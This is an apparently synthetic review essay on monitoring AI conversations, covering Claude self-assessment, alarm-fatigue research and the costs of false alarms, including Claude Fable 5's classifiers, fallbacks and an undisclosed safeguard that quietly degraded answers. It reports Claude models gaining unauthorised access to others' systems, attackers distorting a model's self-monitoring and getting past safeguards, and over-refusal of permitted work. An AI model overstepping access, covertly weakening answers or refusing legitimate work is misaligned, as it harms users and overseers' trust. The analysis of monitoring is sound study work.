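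When events are very rare, ranking may not be enough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for more cases like the four in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts, from safety testing, training and other sources, flagged 9.2 million. Reading those at five minutes each would have taken people almost 96,000 eight-hour shifts. Claude reviewed them instead, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The first scan looked only for signs of internet access, and most of its flags were correct by that standard, but only about one in 2.3 million corresponded to a serious incident.

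### Anthropic's self-assessment

Ranking requires a good score that takes little enough compute to run on every conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to get one by having Claude rate its own conversations. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude briefly assesses whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. Claude also gives a one-sentence explanation.

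This takes little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) puts the increase at under 2% in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户*. Users don't see the assessments, which are also left out of the context for later turns.

Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger classifier. At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. In a test of four model sizes, detection at the same false positive rate rose with size, from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest.

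The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so sensitivity to real harm could be lower or higher. If the stronger classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations, and self-assessment catches 78% of those and no others, its true sensitivity is 62%. If self-assessment also finds harm that the stronger classifier misses, its sensitivity could exceed 78%. The 1% has the same weakness if Anthropic measured it against the same classifier, because a correct alert would count as false whenever that classifier missed the harm. Mistakes that both systems make would count as successes, and there may be a fair number of these, since Claude learned to write the assessments from a more capable Claude model.

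The comparison does show that a check that is very cheap to run can reproduce most of an expensive one's judgments, especially on the cases the expensive one ranks as most urgent. The use of self-assessment since June 2026 is better evidence that it finds real harm. Zhang and colleagues report that it revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. In one case, according to 凤凰网, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer. We can't tell from such successes how many false alerts reviewers also read.

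The two published rates alone don't determine what share of self-assessment's flags would match the stronger classifier's, because that share also depends on how often the classifier flags conversations. If it flags 1% of conversations, about 44% of self-assessment's flags would match. If it flags 0.1%, only 7% would. These figures assume that the published 1% false alarm rate applies to a whole conversation. If it applies to each assessment, long conversations will raise more false alerts, because Claude makes a new assessment after every reply.

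O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, argues that a prompt that tricks Claude into giving a harmful answer may also distort its judgment of that answer. A separate monitor would at least not have taken part in the conversation. Agreement measured on ordinary traffic would not show how often skilled attackers distort Claude's judgment this way.

Anthropic uses the assessments for review after the fact, not to block replies. Each night it groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in a day to its safety team. Bayes' rule shows why looking for several flags helps. Suppose one account in 1,000 is harmful, and self-assessment flags 78% of conversations from harmful accounts and 1% from harmless ones. After one flag, the chance that the account is harmful is about 7%. Flags on two conversations would raise it to 86% if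 false alarms were independent, but false alarms tend to come from the same people. With the correlation of 0.1 used earlier, a harmless account that has had one false alarm has a 10.9% chance of another in its next conversation, and two flags raise the chance of harm only to about 36%.

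## How people respond when most alarms are false

Nobody appears to have published a study of how people who review AI conversations behave after weeks of mostly false alerts. The closest evidence comes from hospitals, where bedside monitors track patients' heartbeat, breathing and blood oxygen, and nurses decide which alarms to answer. Most hospital alarms need no action. Hospital staff call it alarm fatigue when people exposed to many such alarms respond more slowly or less often. The evidence that these alarms make nurses respond worse is weaker than the term's popularity suggests.

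### Alarm counts in intensive care

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The 461 patients set off more than 2.5 million alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. About 380,000 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, which is about one every eight minutes.

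Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of arrhythmia (abnormal heart rhythm). They checked each alarm against seven electrical recordings of the heartbeat and, where available, blood pressure and oxygen readings, and judged 88.8% false. Some false alarms came from movement, such as a patient brushing his teeth, which can look like a deadly rhythm on most of the recordings.

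Like a conversation monitor's false alarms, the alarms were concentrated in a few cases. One patient, whose heartbeat signal was weak in six of the seven recordings, set off 45% of the alarms that the nurses examined, while 211 patients set off none. That patient doesn't explain the high error rate, because even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

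A true alarm can also be useless. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that starts in the lower chambers of the heart, and the treatment guideline that Drew and colleagues used calls for drugs only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. They excluded one patient whose implanted device corrected each episode. Of the remaining 168 true alarms for this rhythm, only 12 were for episodes that lasted that long. Including false alarms, about one ventricular tachycardia alarm in 300 signalled an episode that needed treatment. Those 12 episodes occurred in six patients, five of whom died, so nurses could not safely ignore this kind of alarm either.

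Brief alarms were also common in a Kenyan newborn unit. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms there from devices that measure pulse and blood oxygen, and 87% lasted 30 seconds or less.

Hospital researchers often count "actionable" alarms, which require someone to do something, instead of true ones. If 99% of alarms are nonactionable, that doesn't mean 99% are false, because a true alarm may need no response. Likewise, when a classifier correctly flags a novel about suicide, the reviewer has nothing to do.

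### Nurses on video

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 40 patients' rooms at a children's hospital for a total of 210 hours, using up to six cameras per room. Half the sessions were in intensive care and half were on an ordinary ward. They timed how long 36 nurses took to come to the room or look in after an alarm. In intensive care, 76% of the alarms about a patient's condition were accurate, but only 13% were actionable. On the ward, 39% were accurate and 1% were actionable.

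The researchers selected potentially critical alarms that sounded while no staff were in the room. They compared the response times with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. The modelled times in the table come from a curve they fitted to all the responses.

| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care, median | Intensive care, modelled | Ward, median | Ward, modelled |
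|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 2.8 min | 9.8 min | 7.7 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 5.3 min | 11.6 min | 11.5 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 8.5 min | 8.3 min | 15.6 min |

In intensive care, nurses took much longer to respond to patients with more alarms. On the ward, the median response time was shortest after 80 or more alarms, and the modelled time rose only because some responses were extremely slow. A quarter of responses in that group took at least 58 minutes, compared with 18 minutes in the group with the fewest previous alarms. The 80-or-more group contains only 58 alarms, which may have come from a few children.

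Alarm fatigue would produce this pattern, but other causes could too. A child with 80 alarms in two hours may have a loose sensor that the nurse already knows about, or the nurse may have just checked on him. The study was too small to adjust for differences between patients or nurses, and Bonafide and colleagues presented it as exploratory.

They then ran a larger study on one unit of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, with 100 children, 38 nurses and 551 hours of video, and this time they did adjust for such differences. The link disappeared. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time. Several other things did:

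| Situation | Response time | Comparison | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal arrhythmia alarm | 1.2 min | Any other alarm | 10.4 min |
| Nurse has one patient | 3.5 min | Nurse has more than two | 10.6 min |
| Patient had an earlier alarm that needed intervention | 5.5 min | No such alarm | 10.7 min |
| No family in the room | 6.3 min | Family in the room | 11.7 min |
| Nurse has under a year's experience | 4.4 min | A year or more | 8.8 min |

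Most of these differences make sense if nurses are estimating how likely an alarm is to matter. A parent in the room would probably call for help in an emergency, and a child who needed help earlier is more likely to need it again. Bonafide and colleagues proposed the same explanation, that nurses use rules of thumb to judge whether an alarm signals a threat to life.

These judgments seem to have been good. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, or one in 235. Nurses responded to the actionable ones in under a minute on average, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*. That average is hard to reconcile with the idea that false alarms had left the nurses unable to notice real ones, though an average over at most 50 alarms is little evidence about rare, disastrous delays.

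People may leave an alarm unanswered because the situation reassures them, rather than because they are fatigued. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses failed to respond to nearly 70% of alarms in pediatric unit* describes a study in which researchers watched nine nurses for 61 hours. The nurses chose not to respond to 67% of alarms, most often because of "reassuring clinical context", such as a medical team already in the room.

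### How much of the evidence is opinion

The two video studies are especially important because few others measured the link. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) found 24 observational studies published up to April 2015, and 23 of them covered only one hospital each. The share of actionable alarms ranged from under 1% to 36%.

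Only two of the 24 studies tested whether nurses who had heard more alarms responded more slowly. One was the 2015 video study. In the other, on an adult ward, nurses took 58 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds to respond to the quarter with the fewest. That study found no link between response time and false alarms specifically, so the slower responses may reflect the total number of alarms or something about the patients who set them off.

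More recent reviews rely heavily on nurses' self-reports. In *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 articles, which they included regardless of quality. In one, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. In another, 75% said alarms increased their physical exhaustion. These self-reports are good reasons to reduce alarms for the nurses' sake, but they can't show how much later patients get help.

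Surveys of this kind can also produce answers that seem inconsistent. *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* (Sowan, Tarriela and colleagues, 2015) surveyed all 39 nurses on one intensive care unit. Nearly all agreed that nuisance alarms are frequent, reduce trust, and lead staff to turn alarms off inappropriately. Yet about half also agreed that nearly all alarms require the nurse to take action. Perhaps they counted walking over to silence an alarm as an action. In a much larger American survey from 2011, 78% agreed that nuisance alarms reduce trust, which suggests that this unit had worse problems than most.

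*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about wearable sensors, a newer technology. Of 48 studies that examined their alerts, 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Some hospitals had switched off or avoided alarms because staff had previously found them unsustainable.

### Removing alarms in a simulator

To test whether false alarms cause poor responses, researchers have to change the alarms and hold everything else constant. Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues did this in a simulated hospital unit for *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (2018). Ten nurses and 20 nursing assistants looked after three mannequins, one of them connected to a monitor, while also making calls and giving medicine. Half the participants had 18 alarms under the default settings. The other half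 had 11, because the researchers had removed seven that needed no action.

Participants responded to 68.9% of alarms under the default settings and 86.7% under the modified ones. They also rated their workload lower when there were fewer alarms. Participants with a higher workload tended to respond to a smaller share of alarms (correlation −0.54).

The higher response rate may not be evidence of alarm fatigue, because the same eight alarms needed action in both groups. Someone who answered those eight and half of the others would respond to 72% of alarms in the group with 18 and 86% in the group with 11, which is close to the observed rates. The improvement could therefore come entirely from removing alarms that people were right to skip. The drop in the share of responses with a mistake, from 9.5% to 2.6%, is better evidence of a real benefit. Hospitals have also cut alarms in trials, but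 there is more evidence on the number of alarms than on patients' safety.

### Precision and probability matching

Laboratory experiments can vary the precision of warnings directly. One of the earliest, reported in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995), interrupted participants' work on a tracking task with warnings. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and quick responses.

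Participants responded quickly when most warnings were correct, but most of their responses were slow when few warnings were correct. When the share of correct warnings was in between, response times fell into two clusters, one fast and one slow. Participants seem to have switched between dropping the tracking task at once and letting the warning wait. Getty and colleagues found these strategies "essentially optimal" for the bonuses and penalties on offer.

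People responded less sensibly in other experiments. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of people matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, which psychologists call probability matching. If a quarter of the alarms were true, they would respond to about a quarter. The other 10% or so responded to all alarms or none.

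Probability matching would cause reviewers to miss most of the users a conversation monitor correctly flags. In the earlier example, the monitor flagged 135 of 150 suicidal users, and its precision was 12%. A reviewer who matched that precision would open 12% of the alerts. If she couldn't tell true alerts from false ones before opening them, she would find about 16 of the 135 users, and the share of suicidal users caught would fall from 90% to 11%.

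Matching is also never the best strategy when alerts look alike and there is time to open them all. Every alert has the same chance of being real, so if one is worth opening, they all are. Suppose an alert takes five minutes to check and finding a real case is worth ten hours of a reviewer's time. Checking is worthwhile whenever precision is above 5/600, or about 0.8%. At 12% precision, the reviewer should open every alert. If the monitor checks each of 50 turns and precision falls below 0.4%, she should open none. Most companies would value a life at far more than ten hours of work, which favours opening the alerts even at that precision.

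When reviewers don't have time to read every alert, the number they open should depend on how many they can handle, not on how many they expect to be true.

### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

An alarm system also affects people when it is silent. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings*, distinguishes compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which is trusting that all is well when there is no alarm. His example is a cockpit warning of ice in the carburettor, which can stop an engine. A pilot complies by dealing with the ice when the warning comes on, and relies on the system by not looking for ice while the warning is off.

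In the simplest theory, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether these effects are separate. In their experiment, 32 students did a tracking task while an imperfect automated aid helped them watch for system failures. An aid prone to misses seemed to reduce only reliance, as the theory predicts. An aid prone to false alarms reduced both, and it hurt overall performance more. People who stop trusting a system's alarms may also stop trusting it when it is silent, and go back to checking everything themselves.

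Other experiments support accepting more false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that people made more accurate judgments and did better on a simultaneous task with an alert system that raised four false alarms for every miss. They concluded that systems prone to misses appear to harm performance and that higher false alarm rates can be justified. But four to one is a very low ratio for a monitor of rare harm. The suicide monitor in the earlier example raises 999 false alarms for 15 misses, or about 67 to one.

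The best-known counterexample from real work comes from air traffic control. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts that two aircraft might come too close. About 45% were false, and the false alert rate was much higher at some control centres than at others. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert went off.

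This result shows that people can work well with an alarm that is often wrong. It may not extend to alarms that are nearly always wrong, since more than half of these alerts were true. Controllers also watch the traffic themselves, so they can judge an alert in seconds and may spot a danger without one.

People can also comply too much with warnings. In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), participants judged a displayed stimulus with the help of warnings, some of them uninformative. They partly learned to discount the uninformative warnings but kept responding to them throughout the experiment, and had the most trouble ignoring them when they were built into the display being judged. A reviewer who reads a conversation with the suspicious sentences already highlighted may have the same trouble and see a threat in what would otherwise look like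 an ordinary joke.

### Reminders and browser warnings

A reviewer's work is more like handling software alerts than bedside alarms, because software alerts appear silently on a screen. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, used the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York to compare two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts. One is overload, in which clinicians get too many alerts to separate the useful ones from the rest. The other is desensitisation, in which they stop noticing an alert because they have seen it so often.

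The records contained about 1.3 million reminders, for example that a patient was due for a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Clinicians typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug warnings. They were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. If that pattern held over three extra reminders, acceptance would fall by about two thirds.

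Clinicians were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients they saw made no detectable difference. These results come from comparing clinicians, so those who received more reminders may have differed in other ways, such as having sicker patients, although the analysis adjusted for some of this.

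Ancker and colleagues then followed six newly introduced reminders, using data from 46 clinicians. Acceptance did not peak early and then decline, as it should have if clinicians were becoming desensitised. However, the researchers cite an earlier study with the opposite result, in which the response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

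People may not use alerts even if they don't find them tiring. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study, staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared at a bad moment, such as when they opened a patient's record to do something else. One participant reported no fatigue from the hospital's alerts because "we don't rely on those alerts", an answer that would look like a success in a survey that measured only fatigue.

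A study of security warnings provides better evidence that repetition itself can dull attention. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) spent three weeks showing people warnings about the permissions that mobile apps requested. People heeded the warnings less and less (habituation), but the decline was much smaller for those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. A new colour or layout doesn't make a warning any more likely to be correct, so a purely rational user would have had no reason to heed the changing warnings more.

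People still heed some warnings despite habituation. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Users continued past fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing (fake sites that steal passwords). For warnings about a site's security certificate, they continued 70% of the time in Chrome but 33% in Firefox. The two browsers differed in how they presented these warnings and how often they repeated them.

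### Lost attention or good judgment

Much of what is called alarm "fatigue" may be a sensible reaction to low precision, rather than a sign that people have lost some ability to respond. The two explanations predict different behaviour. If people are judging which alarms deserve a response, they should respond quickly to those that look serious, and their responses should improve as soon as they learn that the monitor has become more accurate. If they have lost attention, they may miss even an alarm they would have considered urgent, and telling them that the monitor has improved may not be enough.

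The better hospital studies mostly suggest that staff use judgment about which alarms need a response. Nurses responded to lethal arrhythmia alarms within 1.2 minutes, and recent nonactionable alarms did not slow them down once the researchers adjusted for other factors. Ancker's results on repeated reminders also fit this explanation, since a reminder gives a doctor little new information if they have already considered and rejected it for the same patient.

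Still, people can stop paying attention to alarms, and this may matter most in rare cases that studies of average response times are too small to detect. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low heart rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Nurses sometimes hear an alarm and decide that it can wait, but it is much harder to explain a missed alarm that way when nobody remembers hearing it.

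The Philadelphia nurses also became a little slower with each hour of their shift. Tiredness alone could explain this, in which case the remedy would be shorter shifts rather than a better monitor.

A rational response to alarms can still harm patients. Participants in Getty's experiment earned bonuses for both tracking and answering warnings, and their strategies were optimal under those incentives. A nurse who lets an alarm wait saves time, but the patient bears the risk. A company that pays or ranks its reviewers by the number of alerts they close gives them a similar reason to dismiss alerts quickly. Training these reviewers to be more vigilant would do little, because they would be responding sensibly to their incentives.

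### From nurses to reviewers

Low precision and repetition are also problems for people who review AI conversations. Repetition may be even worse for them, because a flagged message that stays in the conversation can trigger one new alert and nine repeats. Ancker's findings suggest that these repeats would make a reviewer less likely to act on other alerts as well.

False alarms in AI monitoring are also concentrated in a few accounts. A reviewer who has dismissed 20 alerts about the same toxicologist will expect the next one to be false, and she will usually be right. The nurses similarly responded more slowly to patients who had not needed help before. The danger in both cases is that the reviewer or nurse won't notice when the person's situation changes.

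A bedside alarm wakes patients, interrupts conversations and gives nurses headaches, while an alert in a review queue is silent and waits until someone opens it. Instead of ignoring a sound, a reviewer can skim the conversation and mark it as low risk. The company's log would then show a completed review, whereas a hospital can at least see from its records that nobody answered an alarm.

Reviewers also have fewer independent ways to check an alert. A nurse can often tell within seconds whether an alarm is real by looking at the patient, and she knows the type of alarm, the patient's history and whether a parent is in the room. A reviewer has only the text and whatever the monitor adds, such as a score, a category of harm or the one-sentence explanation in Anthropic's self-assessment. These additions may help her find urgent cases quickly, much as the lethal arrhythmia label helped the nurses,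 but they come from the same system that raised the alert and can be wrong for the same reasons.

The lack of feedback may be a bigger problem. A nurse soon finds out whether a patient was in trouble, but a reviewer who decides that a threat was fiction may never learn whether she was right. If she wrongly dismisses a real threat, she will remember it as one more false alarm, and her estimate of the monitor's precision will fall. If she matches her response to that estimate, she will look less carefully at the next alert and dismiss more real threats.

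Time pressure also works differently for a full-time reviewer. A nurse must leave one patient to check on another, and participants in the laboratory experiments had to neglect their tracking task. Reading alerts is the reviewer's main task, so those experiments may overstate how long she would put off an alert. Her pressure comes from the backlog, which can lead her to spend less time on each conversation even if she opens all of them.

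Reliance is the hardest part to compare, because reviewers seldom see conversations that the monitor has not flagged. A nurse may notice that a patient looks ill before any alarm sounds, and air traffic controllers often act before the alert. A reviewer who works only from a queue of alerts has to treat every unflagged conversation as safe, whatever she thinks of the monitor's accuracy. That strengthens the case for tolerating some false alarms, since no one is likely to catch what the monitor misses.

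For users, browser warnings are a closer comparison than hospital alarms. A crime writer may see the same helpline banner dozens of times and learn to close it without reading it. If she later needs help herself, she will see the same banner she has learned to ignore.

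## What false alarms cost the user: refusals, weaker answers and leaving

A user only has to glance at a helpline banner and click it away, but other responses to a false alarm do more harm. The network administrator whose request for a test script set off the monitor on her twentieth turn gets no script if the system refuses. If it ends the conversation, she also has to rebuild an hour's work. If a weaker model takes over, she gets a script that may have a flaw she can't see. Afterwards she may trust the chatbot less, leave log files out of her requests or avoid words like "exploit", and eventually she may switch to another company's chatbot.

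Benchmarks measure weaker answers fairly well, and experiments measure annoyance. Hardly anyone has measured how many people leave.

### Early and late interruptions

A user who is refused on the first turn loses one message, which she can reword or take elsewhere. By turn 90, the conversation contains her files, her decisions and her corrections of the model's mistakes, and a new conversation would start without them. If starting over takes half a minute for each turn already completed, a block that forces her to do so sets her back 5 minutes at turn 10 and 45 minutes at turn 90.

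If there is a fallback, she can choose to continue with the weaker model. Suppose each remaining turn then takes her an extra minute.

| Turn of the false alarm | Cost of starting over | Cost of staying on the weaker model | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 min | 90 min | Start over, 5 min |
| 67 | 33.5 min | 33 min | Stay, 33 min |
| 90 | 45 min | 10 min | Stay, 10 min |

A fallback is therefore worst about two thirds of the way through, when she has done too much to rebuild easily and still has too much left to do. The minutes are invented, and the worst point would be different for another task. She can avoid both problems if editing the flagged message works, but she first has to find the text that caused the alarm, which may be in a file or a search result.

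A late stop can do more damage when an agent changes things as it goes. If it stops halfway through moving customer records to a new database, someone has to work out which records it has already moved.

A block late in a conversation also costs more for customers who pay by use. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, when a classifier blocks a reply partway through, the customer pays for the reply so far and for the text the model read to produce it, which normally includes the earlier conversation. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words), reading 1,000 tokens costs one cent and reading 200,000 costs $2, before any discount for text the model has already processed. Anthropic charges separately for the weaker model's answer but gives a credit because that model has to process the conversation from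 the start.

Chatbots themselves may also refuse more often as a conversation goes on. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested four models on 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each, designed to expose over-refusal (declining or watering down the answer to a harmless request). At each turn, the model saw the new prompt and up to four of its previous responses. Full compliance fell and refusals rose over successive turns. The researchers attribute this to the models' responses straying from those expected in the scenario, with each deviation feeding into the next.

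That explanation makes the result harder to apply to real users. Someone whose chatbot goes off course on turn 6 will usually correct it on turn 7, whereas a scripted conversation continues with the next prompt unchanged. The rise in refusals may therefore be smaller in ordinary use.

Users can also explain themselves after a refusal. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) offers a way to measure how much that helps. Each test conversation opens with a request that looks harmful but has a harmless purpose. A simulated user then follows up in one of seven ways, such as justifying the request, pushing back, asking again with the purpose made clear or switching to a related subtopic. A test that stops at the first refusal can't distinguish users who lose only one turn, because the model helps after a sentence of explanation, from users who never get help with the task.

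An explanation is less likely to work on a separate monitor, which may keep flagging the original message as long as it stays in the conversation. There is good reason not to let an explanation clear a flag easily, because a person who means harm can also claim to be a toxicologist.

### The Claude Fable 5 safeguards

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Flagged requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers cautious. Most requests related to biology and chemistry set them off, although fewer than 5% of all sessions had a request sent to Opus 4.8.

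Anthropic explained in August that it started with a broad biology classifier because a more precise one would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months, and misuse in biology could be catastrophic. A precise classifier is hard to build because the same work can serve good or bad ends. Scientists have to grow a dangerous pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic had also found that the underlying model was good at predicting how a genetic change affects the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, a skill that could help someone design a dangerous virus.

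This argument has some merit even for a biologist who keeps getting blocked. If Anthropic had delayed the model, she would have gone on using Opus 4.8, which answered most of her blocked questions anyway. Compared with a delay, she lost little except the time and money spent on interruptions, while people in other fields got a better model weeks earlier. But the argument works only if she can see the fallback and the weaker model answers. It also weakens with time, because a delay would eventually have ended, but Anthropic still advised against using Fable 5 for professional biology research after the August update.

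#### What the weaker answers were worth

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects results from companies that test AI models and immediately encountered the safeguards. These results help separate the effect of a refusal from that of a weaker answer. One of the companies, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI also scored the model in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.6% when every refusal counted as a failure.

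The difference of about 38 percentage points comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly. These users lost little or nothing from the fallback, whereas a refusal would have been a serious loss. But developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API get the refusal unless they set up the fallback themselves.

Fallbacks reduce performance more on harder work. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, about 35% of tasks triggered the safeguards, and Opus 4.8 took over partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on the tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on the ones it handed over. Opus 4.8 by itself scored 15.8%. If the two groups of tasks were equally difficult, a handover eliminated about three quarters of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8. The groups may have differed in difficulty, though, because the safeguards mostly flagged science tasks.

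In the same test, the coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. A user who didn't check the log could easily have blamed Fable 5 for Opus 4.8's mistakes.

#### The hidden safeguard

The launch announcement left out a fourth safeguard, aimed at developers of rival language models. It originally made Fable 5's own answers less effective instead of switching models, and did so without telling the user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the launch, quotes the system card's description of the methods, which included changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activations and retraining a small part of the model.

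Critics protested immediately. Fortune (2026) reported that they felt a tool should either do what the user asks or tell her that it won't. Dean Ball, a research fellow and writer, called the policy "shockingly hostile and a terrible look", according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. Users also worried that they had paid for answers that Anthropic had deliberately made worse. AI safety researchers could not tell whether their projects would trigger the safeguard, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes them as extremely hesitant to use the model.

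Bayes' rule shows how a rare intervention could damage trust widely. Suppose 5% of Fable 5's answers are poor even without the safeguard, and every answer the safeguard weakens is poor. If the safeguard affects 0.03% of a researcher's requests, which was Anthropic's estimate for all traffic, there is only about a 0.6% chance that a poor answer was weakened deliberately. But Anthropic expected a few organisations to account for most of the effects. In an organisation where the safeguard affects 30% of requests, the chance is about 90%. A researcher who doesn't know how often the safeguard affects her organisation can't tell whether to treat a poor answer as an ordinary mistake or discard it as deliberately weakened.

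Hiding the safeguard also removed a way of correcting it, because users can't report a false alarm that looks like an ordinary mediocre answer. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, user reports of visible false alarms made Anthropic's earlier classifiers more precise.

Anthropic backed down within two days and told Wired, "We made the wrong tradeoff." According to a longer explanation, which Willison quotes along with that statement, a visible safeguard has to be robust because attackers can probe it by changing a request until it gets through. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which had let Anthropic release the model quickly "with very few false positives". By that reasoning, making the safeguard visible would mean more false alarms.

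One person who commented on the essay had already experienced a visible false alarm. Fable 5 had switched to Opus 4.8 while he was checking possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The work was good enough that he would not have detected the switch without the notice. The notice let him report the false alarm or switch back, and users who saw no notice could stop wondering whether they had been switched. A larger number of visible false alarms may well harm users less than a few hidden ones.

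#### Revisions from June to September

On June 12 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers could get past its safeguards and have it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. The model returned on July 1 with a classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in routine coding.

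Programmers lost more than they gained from this if the only benefit was blocking that technique. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. But the government might not have lifted the controls without a stronger safeguard, and a few more false alarms are much better than no access at all.

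Anthropic's August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. For the update, the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, described harmless uses in detail and retrained it. It expected the biggest improvement on everyday questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, which suggests the original classifier had caught many of them. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, now to the newer Opus 5. Because the 85% is an average, a toxicologist could see almost no change even if a biology student is now rarely interrupted.

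Anthropic said the new classifier is better at telling harmless questions from risky ones and still "generally" triggers on dangerous content. It gave no detection rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't work out how much of the 85% came from a better detector and how much from letting more through.

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic said users of Claude Code, its coding agent, could expect "an average of around 60% fewer interventions per session" from the cybersecurity safeguards, as quoted by Logan Kelly on the company Waxell's blog. Like the 5% figure for sessions, this figure includes correct interventions as well as false alarms, and programmers can't work out how many interruptions to expect without the original number.

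Part of the difficulty is that Anthropic's definition of a false positive seems to vary. Its classifiers have a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company blocks on purpose. In August it counted these blocks as false positives. In the system card for Fable 5.1, it defines a false positive as a use that "the classifier is not intended to block", which seems to exclude them. A block on harmless work affects the user equally whether or not it was deliberate.

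The definition of a false positive can also affect the bill. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI development classifiers block before any reply begins, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It says these categories have its lowest false positive rates. But if the biology classifier is meant to block toxicology, a toxicologist could be charged for many blocked questions that don't count as false positives.

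### How people rate a refusal

People strongly prefer getting an answer over a refusal. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Pasch (2025) analysed about 50,000 of these votes in *LLM content moderation and user satisfaction*. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of comparisons, compared with the usual 36%, according to a summary by Kireyev (2026) in *RAW*.

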